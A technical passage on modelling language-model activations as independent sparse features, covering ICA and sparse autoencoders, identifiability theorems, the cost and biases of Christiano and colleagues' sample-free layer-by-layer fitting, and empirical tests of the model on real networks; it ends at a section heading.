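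The resulting components were much less Gaussian than random directions, but the method has limitations as a probability model. The fit describes x divided by its length, so recovering the distribution of x requires a separate model of the length. The length multiplies all the strengths together, and independent features cannot represent this shared scale. A fit with fewer components than dimensions also leaves part of the activation vector undescribed.

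### When the directions are unique

The activations do not determine the features' directions and strengths uniquely. The activation x stays the same if we reorder the features, double a direction while halving its strength, or flip the signs of both. It also stays the same if we shift a strength by a constant and correct for the shift with a fixed vector.

Comon's theorem (1994) states that when m = d, the directions and strengths are determined up to order and scale if the directions are linearly independent, the strengths are independent and not constant, at most one strength is Gaussian, and there is no noise. At most one strength can be Gaussian because if a_1 and a_2 are independent standard normal variables, then so are (a_1 + a_2)/√2 and (a_1 − a_2)/√2, and the two pairs cannot be distinguished from any amount of data.

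The directions can also be unique when there are more features than dimensions, whatever the covariance of the Gaussian noise. Forré proves that if the strengths are independent and non-Gaussian and no two directions are proportional, any two such descriptions of the same distribution have the same number of features and the same directions, up to order and scale.

The distributions of the strengths are harder to determine than the directions. If the directions are linearly independent, which requires m ≤ d, two valid distributions for the same strength can differ only by a shift, a change of scale and added Gaussian noise. With more features than dimensions, Forré's theorem allows larger differences. Where the cumulants exist, they can differ up to some finite order but must be equal at all higher orders.

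These theorems assume that the distribution of x is known exactly, which would take unlimited data. Xiao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate*, studied how much data is needed in a simple case, where q features lie in a plane with their directions spaced at equal angles. The estimator is given the spacing, the number of features and the exact distribution of the strengths, and has to find only the angle by which the whole arrangement has been rotated.

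The angle is unique, up to rotations that map the arrangement onto itself. But for ten features, finding it to within 4.5 degrees with 75% reliability takes at least 60 million observations, and the requirement grows exponentially with the number of features, q. This is because the arrangement's symmetry makes every cumulant of order below 2q the same at every rotation, so with ten features the lowest-order cumulant that depends on the angle has order 20. The data are visibly non-Gaussian, but their excess kurtosis is 0.6 along every direction, so it doesn't help find the angle.

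Real layers should be easier than this case because they have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, their directions are not perfectly symmetrical, and their sparse strengths are much further from Gaussian than the ones Xiao and colleagues used. Still, their result shows that a million activations may not be enough even when a uniqueness theorem holds. Deng and colleagues saw a related problem in artificial data. Their measures of sparsity could become unreliable when there were many more features than dimensions, because the activations then started to look Gaussian.

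### Trading Gaussian strengths against noise

Suppose there are d features whose directions are at right angles and have length 1. Let each strength be a_j = b_j + g_j, where b_j is on or off and g_j is Gaussian with variance τ². The Gaussian parts add the vector g_1v_1 + … + g_dv_d to x, and its covariance is

τ²(v_1v_1ᵀ + … + v_dv_dᵀ) = τ²I

This is the covariance of noise with equal variance in every direction. So a model with strengths b_j + g_j and noise variance σ² gives exactly the same distribution for x as a model with strengths b_j and noise variance σ² + τ², and no measurement of x can distinguish them. For example, if σ and τ are both 0.1, the layer can be described as having on/off features with Gaussian variation in their strengths and noise of standard deviation 0.1, or as having exact on/off features and noise of standard deviation 0.14.

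ICA has no noise term, so it puts all of the noise into the feature strengths. If the feature directions are perpendicular, the noise splits into d independent pieces, one for each feature, and the components stay independent. If the directions overlap, multiplying by the inverse matrix W gives different components correlated noise, so they are no longer independent and the ICA model is wrong.

Requiring equal noise in every direction limits how much Gaussian variance can move between the features and the noise. If there are fewer features than dimensions, the directions that no feature reaches contain only noise, so their variance is σ². Otherwise, if the features' Gaussian parts have different variances, only the smallest can move entirely into the noise, and the others keep the variance above that amount. With more features than dimensions, Gaussian parts can also move between features.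 In a plane, for example, equal Gaussian parts along the two axes give the same circular distribution as equal Gaussian parts along the two diagonals.

Assigning everything Gaussian to the noise is one way to remove the ambiguity. Forré proves that any random variable splits into a Gaussian part and a remainder from which no more Gaussian noise can be separated, and that the split is unique up to a shift. If the strengths have no Gaussian part and the directions are linearly independent, the directions, strengths and noise covariance are all unique, apart from order, scale and shifts. Strengths that are never negative have no Gaussian part, because a variable with a Gaussian part can take any real value. SAEs with exponential priors therefore avoid the ambiguity.

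The choice does not change the distribution of x. It matters when interpreting the features, because the same data can be consistent with a feature that is always slightly on or one that is usually off.

### Choosing the number of features, the prior and the noise

ICA allows at most d features. SAEs allow any number, and adding features nearly always improves the reconstruction. But Baker and Li note that a small dictionary may have one feature for punctuation in general, while a large one has separate features for commas and other marks. A token is never two punctuation marks at once, so these separate features are mutually exclusive, and an independent model represents such features badly. A larger m also makes later read-out calculations slower and less accurate. A sensible way to choose m is to compare the variational bound on held-out activations. The SAE loss is unsuitable for this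 because it isn't a bound on the cross-entropy.

If features are off most of the time, the prior should give nonzero probability to a strength of exactly zero. The exponential prior doesn't, and BeFOND's on/off prior can't represent different strengths. If a feature's strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2 when it is on, an on/off model with strength 1 leaves a variance of 1/3 along that direction, which the noise term has to account for. One can instead take the feature directions from a trained SAE and use a histogram of each feature's recorded strengths as its Q_j.

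The histogram inherits the SAE's errors, and it ends at the largest strength in the sample. A feature that is on for 1% of a million activations gives 10,000 values. If they follow an exponential distribution, the largest will be around ten times the mean. Any probability for a larger strength comes from the distribution shape the researcher assumed.

For the noise, minimising the variational bound gives

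σ² = average of [|x − Vā|² + |v_1|²Var(a_1) + … + |v_m|²Var(a_m)] / d

where ā lists the average strengths under the guess and the variances are also those of the guess. An SAE's squared error omits the variance terms, which makes σ² too small, while the shrinkage in its strengths adds error and pushes the other way. The division is by d, the number of entries in x. The constant in Christiano and colleagues' lemma has the number of features in that place, which doesn't affect λ, but anyone who used it to estimate σ² with 768 dimensions and 10,000 features would get an answer 13 times too small. BeFOND learns a separate variance for each entry of x, which suits layers where some entries are much noisier than others.

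None of these choices can recover a feature that is missing from the sample. A feature that is on for one input in ten million has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million activations.

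## Fitting the model from one layer to the next without samples

A feature that never appears in a sample may still be inferable from the network's weights. Christiano and colleagues use this to fit the independent-features model. They assume their model of one layer is exact and use the weights to derive the distribution it implies for the next layer's activations. They then fit a second independent-features model to that distribution by minimising a variational bound, which they can compute without sampling any inputs. Researchers usually train SAEs on each layer separately, but here each layer's fit starts from the model of the previous layer. Each fit produces another independent-features model, which can serve as the input to the next fit.

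### One step of the network

The known model of the first layer has m_1 features:

x = a_1 v_1 + … + a_{m_1} v_{m_1} + ζ, with noise of variance σ_1²

The network then applies the one-direction step introduced earlier:

y = f(x) = Ax + wψ(u·Ax)

The step multiplies by the weight matrix A, reads off one number along the direction u, bends it with a function ψ such as the ReLU, and adds the result back along the direction w. In every direction at right angles to w, the step is just a matrix multiplication. (Here u always reads and w always writes. In the published proof the two letters change places partway through.)

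The aim is to find the model

y ≈ b_1 r_1 + … + b_{m_2} r_{m_2} + noise of variance σ_2²

that comes closest to the true distribution of y. The unknowns are the new directions r_k, the distribution P_k of each new strength b_k, and σ_2.

The method needs a starting model for the first layer. One can train an SAE on real inputs, or choose the input distribution that makes a catastrophe most likely.

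### Deriving the bound

As with sampled activations, the target is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p(y), where p is the new model's density, and p(y) itself is too expensive to compute. The variational bound follows from Bayes' theorem. For any list of strengths b,

p(y) = p(b) p(y | b) / p(b | y)

Now pick any distribution q over the strengths, as a guess at which features produced y. Take minus the logarithm of both sides, add and subtract log q(b), and average over b drawn from q. The left side does not depend on b, so it stays as it is:

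−log p(y) = KL(q ‖ prior) − average of log p(y | b) − KL(q ‖ posterior)

The only quantity here that is hard to compute is the posterior p(b | y), the exact distribution of the strengths given y. It appears in a KL divergence, which is never negative. Dropping that term can only make the right side larger, and the result is the upper bound from the previous section.

Averaging this over y gives the loss L. Since y = f(x) and x follows the known model of the first layer, the average is over a distribution in d dimensions, not over a sample of recorded activations. Four assumptions make this average computable.

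### The assumptions that make it computable

Christiano and colleagues assume that the strengths in the new model are independent, as they are in the old one. They also assume that the strengths are independent under the guess once y is known, so q(b | y) is a product of separate guesses q_k(b_k | y). KL(q ‖ prior) is then a sum of m_2 divergences, each between distributions of a single number.

Each guess q_k may depend on y only through a small number t of weighted sums of y's entries. With t = 1, the guess for feature k depends on a single weighted sum, c_k·y. For an on/off feature, q_k might be a logistic curve that turns c_k·y into a probability of being on. An SAE's encoder also uses one weighted sum per feature, so t = 1 is not an unusual restriction.

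Finally, the new model's noise has the same variance in every direction, so −log p(y | b) is a constant plus |y − Σ b_k r_k|²/2σ_2². The squared length expands into a sum of products of pairs of variables. With noise of another shape, the average might have depended on all of y's entries at once.

There is also a technical assumption that every read-out stays within an interval of length T, which then holds T/ε bins of width ε. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so in practice one has to cut off its tails somewhere beyond any threshold of interest.

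### The central lemma

Each term in the loss now depends on y only through a few read-outs, so the algorithm only needs a way to compute the joint distribution of t read-outs g_1·y, …, g_t·y. The lemma's proof gives a procedure for this that takes about m_1(T/ε)^(t+1) operations, up to logarithmic factors.

1. Substitute the step into the read-outs. Each one becomes g_i·y = g_i·Ax + (g_i·w)ψ(u·Ax). All t of them follow from t + 1 numbers, namely g_1·Ax, …, g_t·Ax and u·Ax, which are linear in x.
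2. Let G be the matrix that produces these t + 1 numbers from x. Then Gx = a_1(Gv_1) + … + a_{m_1}(Gv_{m_1}) + Gζ. Each feature contributes an independent random multiple of a fixed vector in t + 1 dimensions.
3. Convolve the features' contributions one after another on a grid with (T/ε)^(t+1) cells. A fast Fourier transform does each convolution in a time proportional to the number of cells times its logarithm.
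4. Convolve the result with Gζ, which is Gaussian with covariance σ_1²GGᵀ.
5. Go through the cells. A cell at (h_1, …, h_t, s) moves its probability to the point whose i-th coordinate is h_i + (g_i·w)ψ(s).

The extra dimension is there because of the bend. Suppose A is the identity and two on/off features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are each on for 10% of inputs, with no noise. Let u = (1, 1), w = (3, 0) and ψ(s) = ReLU(s − 1), so that the step adds 3 to the first entry when both features are on. To find the distribution of the first entry of y, list the joint values of x_1 and u·x:

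| x_1 | u·x | Probability | First entry of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.01 | 4 |

The first entry is 0 with probability 0.90, 1 with probability 0.09 and 4 with probability 0.01. The separate distributions of x_1 and u·x are not enough to work this out, because multiplying the two distributions would give a probability of 0.009 to the value 3, which never occurs.

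The result is exact apart from the binning. Rounding each feature's contribution to the nearest bin introduces an error of at most half a bin, so 100 features can shift a read-out by up to 50 bins. That is 5% of the range with 1,000 bins and half the range with 100. The typical error is about three bins or fewer, because rounding errors usually largely cancel and a feature that is off contributes exactly zero. A guarantee must still cover the worst case, which limits how coarse the grid can be.

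### Reducing the loss to read-outs

The loss has three parts:

L = Σ_k average KL(q_k ‖ P_k) + (n/2) log(2πσ_2²) + average |y − Σ b_k r_k|² / 2σ_2²

where n is the number of entries in y.

The guess for feature k depends on t numbers, and the lemma gives their distribution. To compute the KL part, one finds the divergence between q_k and P_k for each possible value of those numbers by summing over the bins of b_k, then averages these divergences with the lemma's probabilities.

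The middle part is a formula with nothing to average.

The squared error needs more work. Write s_k for the mean of the guess q_k and ŷ = s_1 r_1 + … + s_{m_2} r_{m_2} for the average reconstruction. Since the guess treats the strengths as independent, the squared error splits into

average |y − ŷ|² + Σ_k |r_k|² × average variance of q_k

The variances depend on the same t numbers as the divergences, so they come from the same grids. Expanding the square gives

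average |y|² − 2 Σ_k average[(r_k·y) s_k] + Σ_k Σ_l (r_k·r_l) average[s_k s_l]

The average of |y|² splits again, into the average of |Ax|², twice the average of (w·Ax)ψ(u·Ax), and |w|² times the average of ψ(u·Ax)². For |Ax|² there is an exact formula in terms of the means and variances of the old strengths:

|Σ_j mean(a_j) Av_j|² + Σ_j Var(a_j)|Av_j|² + σ_1² trace(AAᵀ)

The other two pieces need the joint distribution of w·Ax and u·Ax, on a two-dimensional grid.

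The term average[(r_k·y) s_k] involves the t numbers that determine s_k and one more read-out, r_k·y. By the lemma, computing it takes a grid of t + 2 dimensions.

In the last term of the loss, s_k depends on t read-outs and s_l on another t. Their joint distribution needs a separate grid of 2t + 1 dimensions for each pair of features. Christiano and colleagues conclude that, for fixed t, the whole loss can be computed in time polynomial in the number of bins, features and entries.

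For a fixed guess, the loss is smallest when P_k is the average of q_k over all y, σ_2² is the average squared error divided by n, and the directions r_k solve a least-squares problem. Only the guess itself, including the read-outs c_k, needs a search such as gradient descent, and the grids must be recomputed every time the c_k change.

### What a small case costs

Let both models have 100 features, use 1,000 bins per read-out, and take t = 1. Ignoring logarithmic factors, one evaluation of the loss costs:

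| Term | Grid | Operations per grid | Number of grids | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergences and variances | 2 dimensions, 10^6 cells | 10^8 | 100 | 10^10 |
| Average of (r_k·y) s_k | 3 dimensions, 10^9 cells | 10^11 | 100 | 10^13 |
| Average of s_k s_l, for k ≠ l | 3 dimensions, 10^9 cells | 10^11 | 4,950 | 5 × 10^14 |

The pairwise term accounts for nearly all the operations. The logarithm in the fast Fourier transform multiplies the count by about 30, which brings the total to about 1.5 × 10^16. A processor that sustains 10^14 operations a second would take two and a half minutes to evaluate the loss once. A fit that needs 1,000 evaluations would take nearly two days.

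Sampling takes much less computation if the only goal is to know the loss. When both layers have 100 entries, drawing a vector x, applying the step, estimating the strengths and reconstructing y takes around 40,000 multiplications. With 5 × 10^14 operations, one could do this for over ten billion vectors and estimate the loss far more precisely than the accuracy of the grid warrants. The sample-free calculation is therefore worthwhile only for finding what a sample of ten billion vectors would still miss.

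If the guess for feature k reads y along r_k itself, the middle row of the table needs only two-dimensional grids. The pairwise term has no such shortcut because it involves two different features. Using only 100 bins per read-out would make the three-dimensional grids a thousand times smaller, but the worst-case rounding error would then reach half the range.

Raising t to 2 would let each guess depend on y along two directions. The pairwise grids would then have five dimensions and 10^15 cells, each grid taking about eight petabytes to store. So the theorem's polynomial-time guarantee holds for every fixed t, but the method is practical for t = 1 at most.

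### One step for every neuron

A real layer is nonlinear in many directions of its input, while f is nonlinear in only one. Christiano and colleagues therefore split the layer into as many steps as it has neurons. They keep the old layer's activations in place, compute the new ones one at a time, each in a spare coordinate, and drop the old activations in the final step.

An ordinary ReLU layer does not need the spare coordinates. For any number h, ReLU(h) = h + ReLU(−h), so a step with ψ(s) = ReLU(−s) that reads and writes along one coordinate changes that coordinate from h to ReLU(h) and leaves the others unchanged. We multiply by the weight matrix in the first step and then rectify one neuron per step, with A equal to the identity from the second step onwards.

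Either way, a layer of 100 neurons takes 100 steps, and each needs its own fit. At two days per fit, one very small layer would take about six months. For a width of 256 with 256 features in each model, evaluating the loss once takes about 8 × 10^15 operations per step, or 2 × 10^18 for the whole layer, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between words, is worse because it multiplies activations by each other. Each product takes two steps, one for each square in xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, since each square is nonlinear along one direction. Suppose one attention head of dimension 64 scores how strongly each of ten words should attend to itself and the words before it. There are 55 pairs of words and 64 products per pair, so the scoring alone takes 7,040 steps.

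Christiano and colleagues regard this as a serious obstacle, less because of running time than because they expect that following a model through so many steps would accumulate an unacceptable amount of error. Refitting isn't exact even when f is exactly the identity, so it can still introduce error after the first step of a ReLU layer, when the map is the identity except along one coordinate.

### Why the identity map comes out wrong

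Suppose f(x) = x and the first layer's model is known perfectly. The second layer then has the same distribution as the first, so the best possible fit is a copy of the first layer's model, but minimising the bound does not always produce that copy. Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is the previous section's pair of on/off features separated by a small angle.

The factorised guess causes the problem. Suppose the angle is 5°, the noise is σ = 0.1, and each feature is on for 10% of inputs. If exactly one feature is on, y lies near (1, 0) or near (0.996, 0.087). These points are 0.087 apart, less than one noise standard deviation, so y shows that one feature is on but gives only weak evidence about which. When y falls halfway between the points, the exact posterior is 50% "only the first" and 50% "only the second".

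No product of separate guesses can express this. If each feature gets a probability of ½, the product puts a quarter of its weight on "neither" and a quarter on "both". Those two outcomes are nearly impossible given y, so the KL divergence is very large. The best factorised guess treats one feature as on and the other as off, which gives a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, at the halfway point. The average over inputs with exactly one feature on is about 0.42 nats. Such inputs make up 18% of the total, so the bound for the perfect copy is about 0.075 nats above its true cross-entropy.

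A wrong model could merge the pair into one feature that points halfway between the two directions, with a strength of 0, 1 or 2 depending on how many of the original features are on. With only one feature, a factorised guess is exact, so the bound has no gap. The merged model's only error is leaving out the sideways displacement of ±0.044 when exactly one original feature is on. The noise mostly hides this displacement, so the error adds only about 0.0014 nats to the bound. The bound is therefore lower for the merged model than for the true one, and minimising it moves the fit away from the true model.

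The minimiser may be some third model, but it cannot have the right distribution. Forré's uniqueness theorem implies that an independent-features model that reproduces the layer exactly must use the original two directions, and any such model has the gap of 0.075.

The damage is small in this example, where the merged model is off by only 0.0014 nats, but it grows with the angle. At 11.5° the merged model still scores better, at 0.029 nats against 0.034, and its error is twenty times larger than in the first example. At wide angles the problem disappears for on/off features with little noise, because it is then clear from y which feature is on.

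Strengths that vary continuously are harder on the method. Turner, Berkes and Sahani, in *Technical Report for Biases in Variational Learning*, worked out the case of two Gaussian strengths of variance 1 along unit directions at an angle φ. If y is slightly longer than expected in a direction that both features share, either strength could be responsible, so the posterior is a narrow tilted ellipse. A factorised guess has to be an untilted one. As the noise goes to zero, the gap does not vanish but tends to −ln(sin φ), which is 0 at a right angle, 0.35 nats at 45° and 2.4 nats at 5°. (The formula printed for this case is twice as large, but their general expression has the factor of ½.)

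They then held one direction at its true value and learned the other. The variational estimate moved towards a right angle with the fixed direction, and the bias was largest when the true directions were close together. The amount of noise did not affect the bias in numerical checks, but they did not prove this. When they learned the length of a direction instead, the estimate was too small. Using a single best guess for the strengths, as an SAE does, also pushed the directions towards a right angle, but by less.

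The same bias appears with sparse strengths and more features than dimensions. An appendix to *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) tests three features with heavy-tailed strengths in a plane. The fit started at the true directions and optimised a separate guess for every data point, which rules out a weak encoder as the cause. The directions still drifted towards perpendicular. When the KL term was weighted fivefold, a common variation, one feature vanished and the other two ended up at right angles.

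The bias therefore comes from the bound and the factorised guess, so fitting to samples has it too. Fitting to recorded activations introduces this error once per layer, while the analytic method introduces it once per neuron, with each step starting from the previous result.

The obvious remedies either enlarge the calculation that the lemma allows or make it impossible. A guess that treats overlapping features jointly could represent "one or the other", but it would depend on more read-outs at a time, which adds dimensions to the grid. Alternatively, the features can compete, as in BeFOND, where each feature's probability depends on what the others already account for. Vafaii and colleagues report that on synthetic data BeFOND recovers the true directions better than one-pass encoders, by a margin that grows with superposition. But after a few rounds of updates, its guess for one feature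 depends on the read-outs of all the others. The guess then no longer depends on y through only t numbers, so the calculation is no longer possible.

### What anyone has built since

Christiano and colleagues rightly describe the paper as a proof of possibility. It contains a theorem but no experiments on a network, and the counterexample above is the only thing they mention checking numerically. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published implementation of the algorithm.

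The Alignment Research Center reported in September 2024 that its experiments with the general approach of modelling activations had not yet beaten importance sampling, which looks for rare inputs by sampling from a distribution tilted towards them. Its first empirical paper, by Wu and Hilton, did not test fitting the model from layer to layer without samples. The center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* lists the methods it compared as importance sampling and activation extrapolation, which relies on a distribution fitted to samples.

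The closest thing to a working successor is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, whose co-authors include Christiano and Robinson. It carries cumulants from layer to layer and has no feature directions to learn. It therefore avoids both obstacles above, since it handles all the neurons of a layer in one update and has no bound to minimise. At width 256 and order 3, it takes 17 million operations per layer, compared with 2 × 10^18 for a single evaluation of the loss here.

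On networks with four hidden layers of that width and random weights, the method estimated the average output more accurately than sampling did with the same number of operations. This held for operation counts spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases sampling needed over 100 times as many operations to match the method's accuracy. The method often took longer to run than sampling, because the team had not seriously tried to optimise the code.

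These results depend on the weights being random. The method in Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* starts from a Gaussian and tracks the lowest-order departures from it, but in a trained network particular higher-order departures can matter much more. The paper conjectures that the algorithm would need some extra "advice" about which ones to track, updated a little with each training step. Nobody has yet shown how to produce this advice. Feature directions would be one natural form for it, because a sparse feature generates large cumulants of every order along a single direction, and the independent-features model stores all of them as one vector and one distribution.

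## Checking the model against real networks

A fitting method returns directions, strengths and a noise variance for any layer, even one that the independent-features model describes badly. To test the fit, researchers can look for clearly non-Gaussian directions, check whether the fitted strengths are independent, and check whether what the features leave out behaves like Gaussian noise. They can also run the rest of the network on vectors drawn from the fitted model, and compare the model with other models on activations not used in the fit. Most published measurements test the full model only indirectly, because they use SAEs or ICA, which fit only part of it.

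### Non-Gaussian directions

If a layer's activations followed a single Gaussian, the read-out along every direction would be Gaussian too. A layer with real features should have some directions whose read-outs are clearly non-Gaussian. Random directions are unlikely to reveal the features, because a read-out along a random direction mixes many of them and looks nearly Gaussian even when they exist.

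Deng and colleagues ran an early version of this check in 2023. Their score approximates the average number of active features when that number is below about 20. On artificial data, it distinguished sparse sums of directions from other distributions. The token embeddings of three families of small language models scored far lower than Gaussian data. In four BERT models, every layer was sparse by this measure, and the first and last were the sparsest.

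Liu and Han have since compared directions one at a time. For each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, they projected the million length-normalised activations from their ICA fits onto 32,768 random directions, the decoder directions of public SAEs and the directions that ICA found. They computed the excess kurtosis of each projection, which is 0 for a Gaussian. In all three models, it was close to 0 for random directions, higher for SAE directions and highest for ICA directions.

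Single components can have a large excess kurtosis. It is 298 for a component that responds to the word "after", 33 for one that responds to scientific citations, and 23 for one that responds to repeated section headers. A noiseless on/off feature would have an excess kurtosis of 298 if it were on for about one input in 300, and 23 if it were on for about one in 28. Human annotators could label 142 of 150 randomly chosen components.

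Word-level features are the easiest to detect with this check. Liu and Han measured how many preceding tokens a component needs before it responds, and this number had a rank correlation of −0.41 to −0.50 with excess kurtosis. A feature that depends on a whole paragraph therefore tends to look closer to Gaussian than one that depends on a single word.

ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, so it would find some even in a finite sample of Gaussian data. Projecting a million Gaussian samples onto the direction of one of them gives an excess kurtosis of about 0.6 in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions and about 5 in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304. Running ICA on Gaussian data with the layer's covariance would be a fairer baseline than random directions. Still, the components above have excess kurtosis well over 5, and SAE training doesn't search for high kurtosis.

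Dividing by length is a more serious limitation because it removes any scale that the strengths share. A layer can therefore pass this check even if its raw activations don't fit the model.

Even single neurons in vision networks have non-Gaussian activations. In *Interpretable Estimation of CNN Deep Feature Density*, Chapman and Farvardin (2024) studied two families of image classifiers, ResNet and VGG. Exponential, gamma and Weibull distributions fitted the outputs of deep layers much better than Gaussians did, and the tails became heavier with depth. Every network had at least one layer with tails heavier than those of an exponential distribution.

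If fitted strengths also have such tails, the exponential prior implied by an SAE will underestimate how often large values occur. Chapman and Farvardin describe tails with a parameter that is 1 for an exponential distribution and larger for heavier tails. An exponential variable exceeds 20 times its mean with probability 2 × 10^-9, compared with 1.4 × 10^-4 for a Weibull variable with a tail parameter of 1.5.

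### Whether the strengths are independent

If two features are each on for 1% of inputs, the model predicts that both are on for 0.01%. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom compared such predictions with observed rates for SAEs on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They concluded that most features are independent, but the observed rates were more spread out than the predicted ones. Many pairs occurred together much less often than predicted, and some occurred together more often.

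A small fraction of the features formed clusters. In one cluster from Gemma 2 2B, a feature for "some of" and a feature for "all of" activated together on phrases ranging from "many of" to "almost all of", with relative strengths that depended on the phrase. In a GPT-2 cluster, features for different senses of "how" activated together when the sense was ambiguous.

The clusters became smaller and rarer as the GPT-2 SAEs grew from 768 to 49,152 features. Clarke and colleagues suggest that finer features are more independent, but part of the trend may come from a shortage of data. With about 30 features on per token, an average feature in the largest SAE is on for one token in 1,600. Two independent features that are each on this often would occur together an average of 0.8 times in two million tokens, so they could not reliably be told apart from a pair that never occurs together. Distinguishing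 the two cases takes about eight million tokens for even one pair, and the SAE has over a billion pairs.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, used a test that considers many features at once. They recorded which SAE features were on for each input and fitted an Ising model, a standard model in physics. It gives each on/off pattern a probability proportional to

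exp(sum of h_i s_i over features + sum of J_ij s_i s_j over pairs)

Here s_i is 1 if feature i is on and 0 otherwise, h_i controls how often feature i is on, and J_ij is the coupling between features i and j. The features are independent exactly when every coupling is zero. Two features tend to be on together if their coupling is positive, and tend to exclude each other if it is negative.

Real features had strong positive and negative couplings. In artificial data, the couplings formed blocks that matched the true groups of dependent features. In a language model, they revealed some new groups of SAE features, as well as groups that together represented concepts the researchers had already located with labelled examples. Bhalla and colleagues note that comparing feature directions is not always enough to find such groups, so the on/off patterns contain information that the directions lack.

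Some of the dependence between features is hierarchical. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) built graphs of parent and child features for SAEs trained on two vision encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, and on the language model Gemma 4 E2B. Most features in the graphs were at the first level, and only two kinds of SAE produced any at the third level or deeper. The graphs varied greatly with the type of SAE. With matching pursuit, which selects features one at a time, the DINOv2 graph contained at most one parent with its children.

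*Tree SAE* (2026) gives evidence that a child feature may be on only when its parent is, even though their meanings are unrelated. This makes it harder to interpret the hierarchy as one of concepts. The independent-features model fails whether or not the meanings are related, because independence depends only on the probabilities of the features being on. A parent that is on for 95% of inputs will be on for about 95% of any other feature's inputs by chance, so overlap is evidence of dependence only if it exceeds that rate.

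SAEs can also make features seem more independent than they are. According to *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), standard encoders select all features from a single projection of the activation vector, which favours uncorrelated features. *Sparse but Wrong* reports that an SAE with too few active features mixes the true ones in a way that depends on the sign of their correlation, and that this still happens when the true directions overlap slightly. The fitted strengths may therefore look independent because of the fitting method, so failing this check is more informative than passing it.

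The most worrying evidence about rare events comes from vision networks. Chapman and Farvardin replaced each feature's value by its rank, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This makes every feature uniformly distributed, so a pair of independent features fills the unit square evenly. In deep layers, many features were independent of one another over their usual range but strongly dependent, positively or negatively, at extreme values.

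A shared scale produces this pattern, as in the earlier example where uncorrelated strengths tended to be extreme on the same inputs. A test on typical values would miss it. Chapman and Farvardin measured the network's own units, so their result does not directly apply to fitted strengths, and better directions might remove some of the dependence. Applying the same ranking test to SAE or ICA strengths in a language model would show whether the dependence remains in that model.

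### Concepts that need more than one direction

The rings for days and months, reported in 2024, are a kind of dependence that no choice of directions can remove. Bhalla and colleagues have since found more such shapes in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote template sentences in which only one concept varied, recorded the activations and plotted them along the directions of greatest variance. Ages, temperatures and days formed smooth curves. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface (a paraboloid), with hue arranged in a circle.

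They also tested whether these shapes affect the output. Moving an activation gradually from the average position for Wednesday to that for Thursday smoothly changed the next-word probabilities. Similar moves changed the model's descriptions of temperatures and its names for colours.

Bhalla and colleagues describe activations as a sum of points, each lying on the curve or surface of one active concept. If the concepts are independent, this extends the independent-features model to curved concepts. They use the model to study how SAEs represent such concepts, and do not claim that networks follow it. An SAE can use a few directions that span the whole curve, or many features that each cover a short stretch of it. Real SAEs mixed the two approaches, and features that cover neighbouring stretches depend strongly on one another.

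These experiments show the shape of a concept when it is present, but a rarely mentioned concept such as the day of the week barely worsens the model's fit, as calculated earlier. One present on nearly every token, such as position in a sentence, would worsen the fit far more if it lay on a curve. Measuring how much of a layer's variance lies on such curves would show how much they matter overall.

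### The part that the features leave out

The model requires the remainder to be Gaussian, equally large in every direction and independent of the features. The main study of real remainders is *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, by Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024). They computed the error of public SAEs on each of about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 150,000 of the activations to train linear predictors of this error and the rest to test them.

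The predictors explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector. This doesn't by itself show that the model fails, because Gaussian noise would also be partly predictable from the activation x, which contains it. Suppose a layer has 100 dimensions, its features have variance 1 along 20 of them and no variance along the other 80, and the noise has variance 0.05 along all 100. Along the 80 dimensions without features, x is the noise, so it predicts the noise perfectly. Along the other 20, x explains about 5% of the noise variance. Across all 100 dimensions, x explains 81% of the noise variance, even though the noise fits the model exactly.

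Predicting the squared length of the error from x is a cleaner test. If the error is Gaussian with mean zero and independent of the features, its squared length has zero covariance with every entry of x, so a linear predictor should explain none of the variance in squared length. In the experiments it explained between 70% and 95%. The size of the error therefore depends strongly on the input, which contradicts the assumption that the noise has a fixed variance.

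Poor estimates of the strengths could contribute, since an SAE that shrinks its strengths makes larger errors when more features are on. But optimising the strengths separately for each input reduced the hardest part of the error only slightly. Missing features more likely cause much of it, because each one makes the error longer whenever it is on. Larger SAEs also made most of their errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

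Engels and colleagues split the error into a part that a linear map can predict from x and a part that it cannot. In the middle layers they studied, the second part stayed about the same size when they used larger SAEs with the same number of active features. New SAEs trained on the second part reconstructed their input less well and found less interpretable features than SAEs trained on the first. The second part is thus a better candidate for noise, but both parts increased the language model's prediction error roughly in proportion to their size.

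Later work has described some of this structure. SAEs often contain dense features, which are on for a large share of inputs and which researchers had suspected were faults of training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that dense features tend to come in pairs pointing in opposite directions. When they removed the subspace that these features occupy and retrained the SAE, few new dense features appeared, so the density is a property of the activations.

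An SAE's strengths cannot be negative, so it needs two opposite directions that are never on together to represent one quantity that can have either sign. The independent-features model can easily accommodate this by using a single direction with a signed strength. However, dense directions rule out equal noise in every direction unless the fit includes them as features.

The remainder also changes with the kind of text. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions under which a trained SAE should have learned a pattern instead of leaving it in the error. The clearest violations appeared when SAEs trained on web text processed computer code, and they involved features that responded to whitespace. A noise variance fitted to ordinary inputs can therefore be wrong for unusual ones.

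### Running the network on made-up activations

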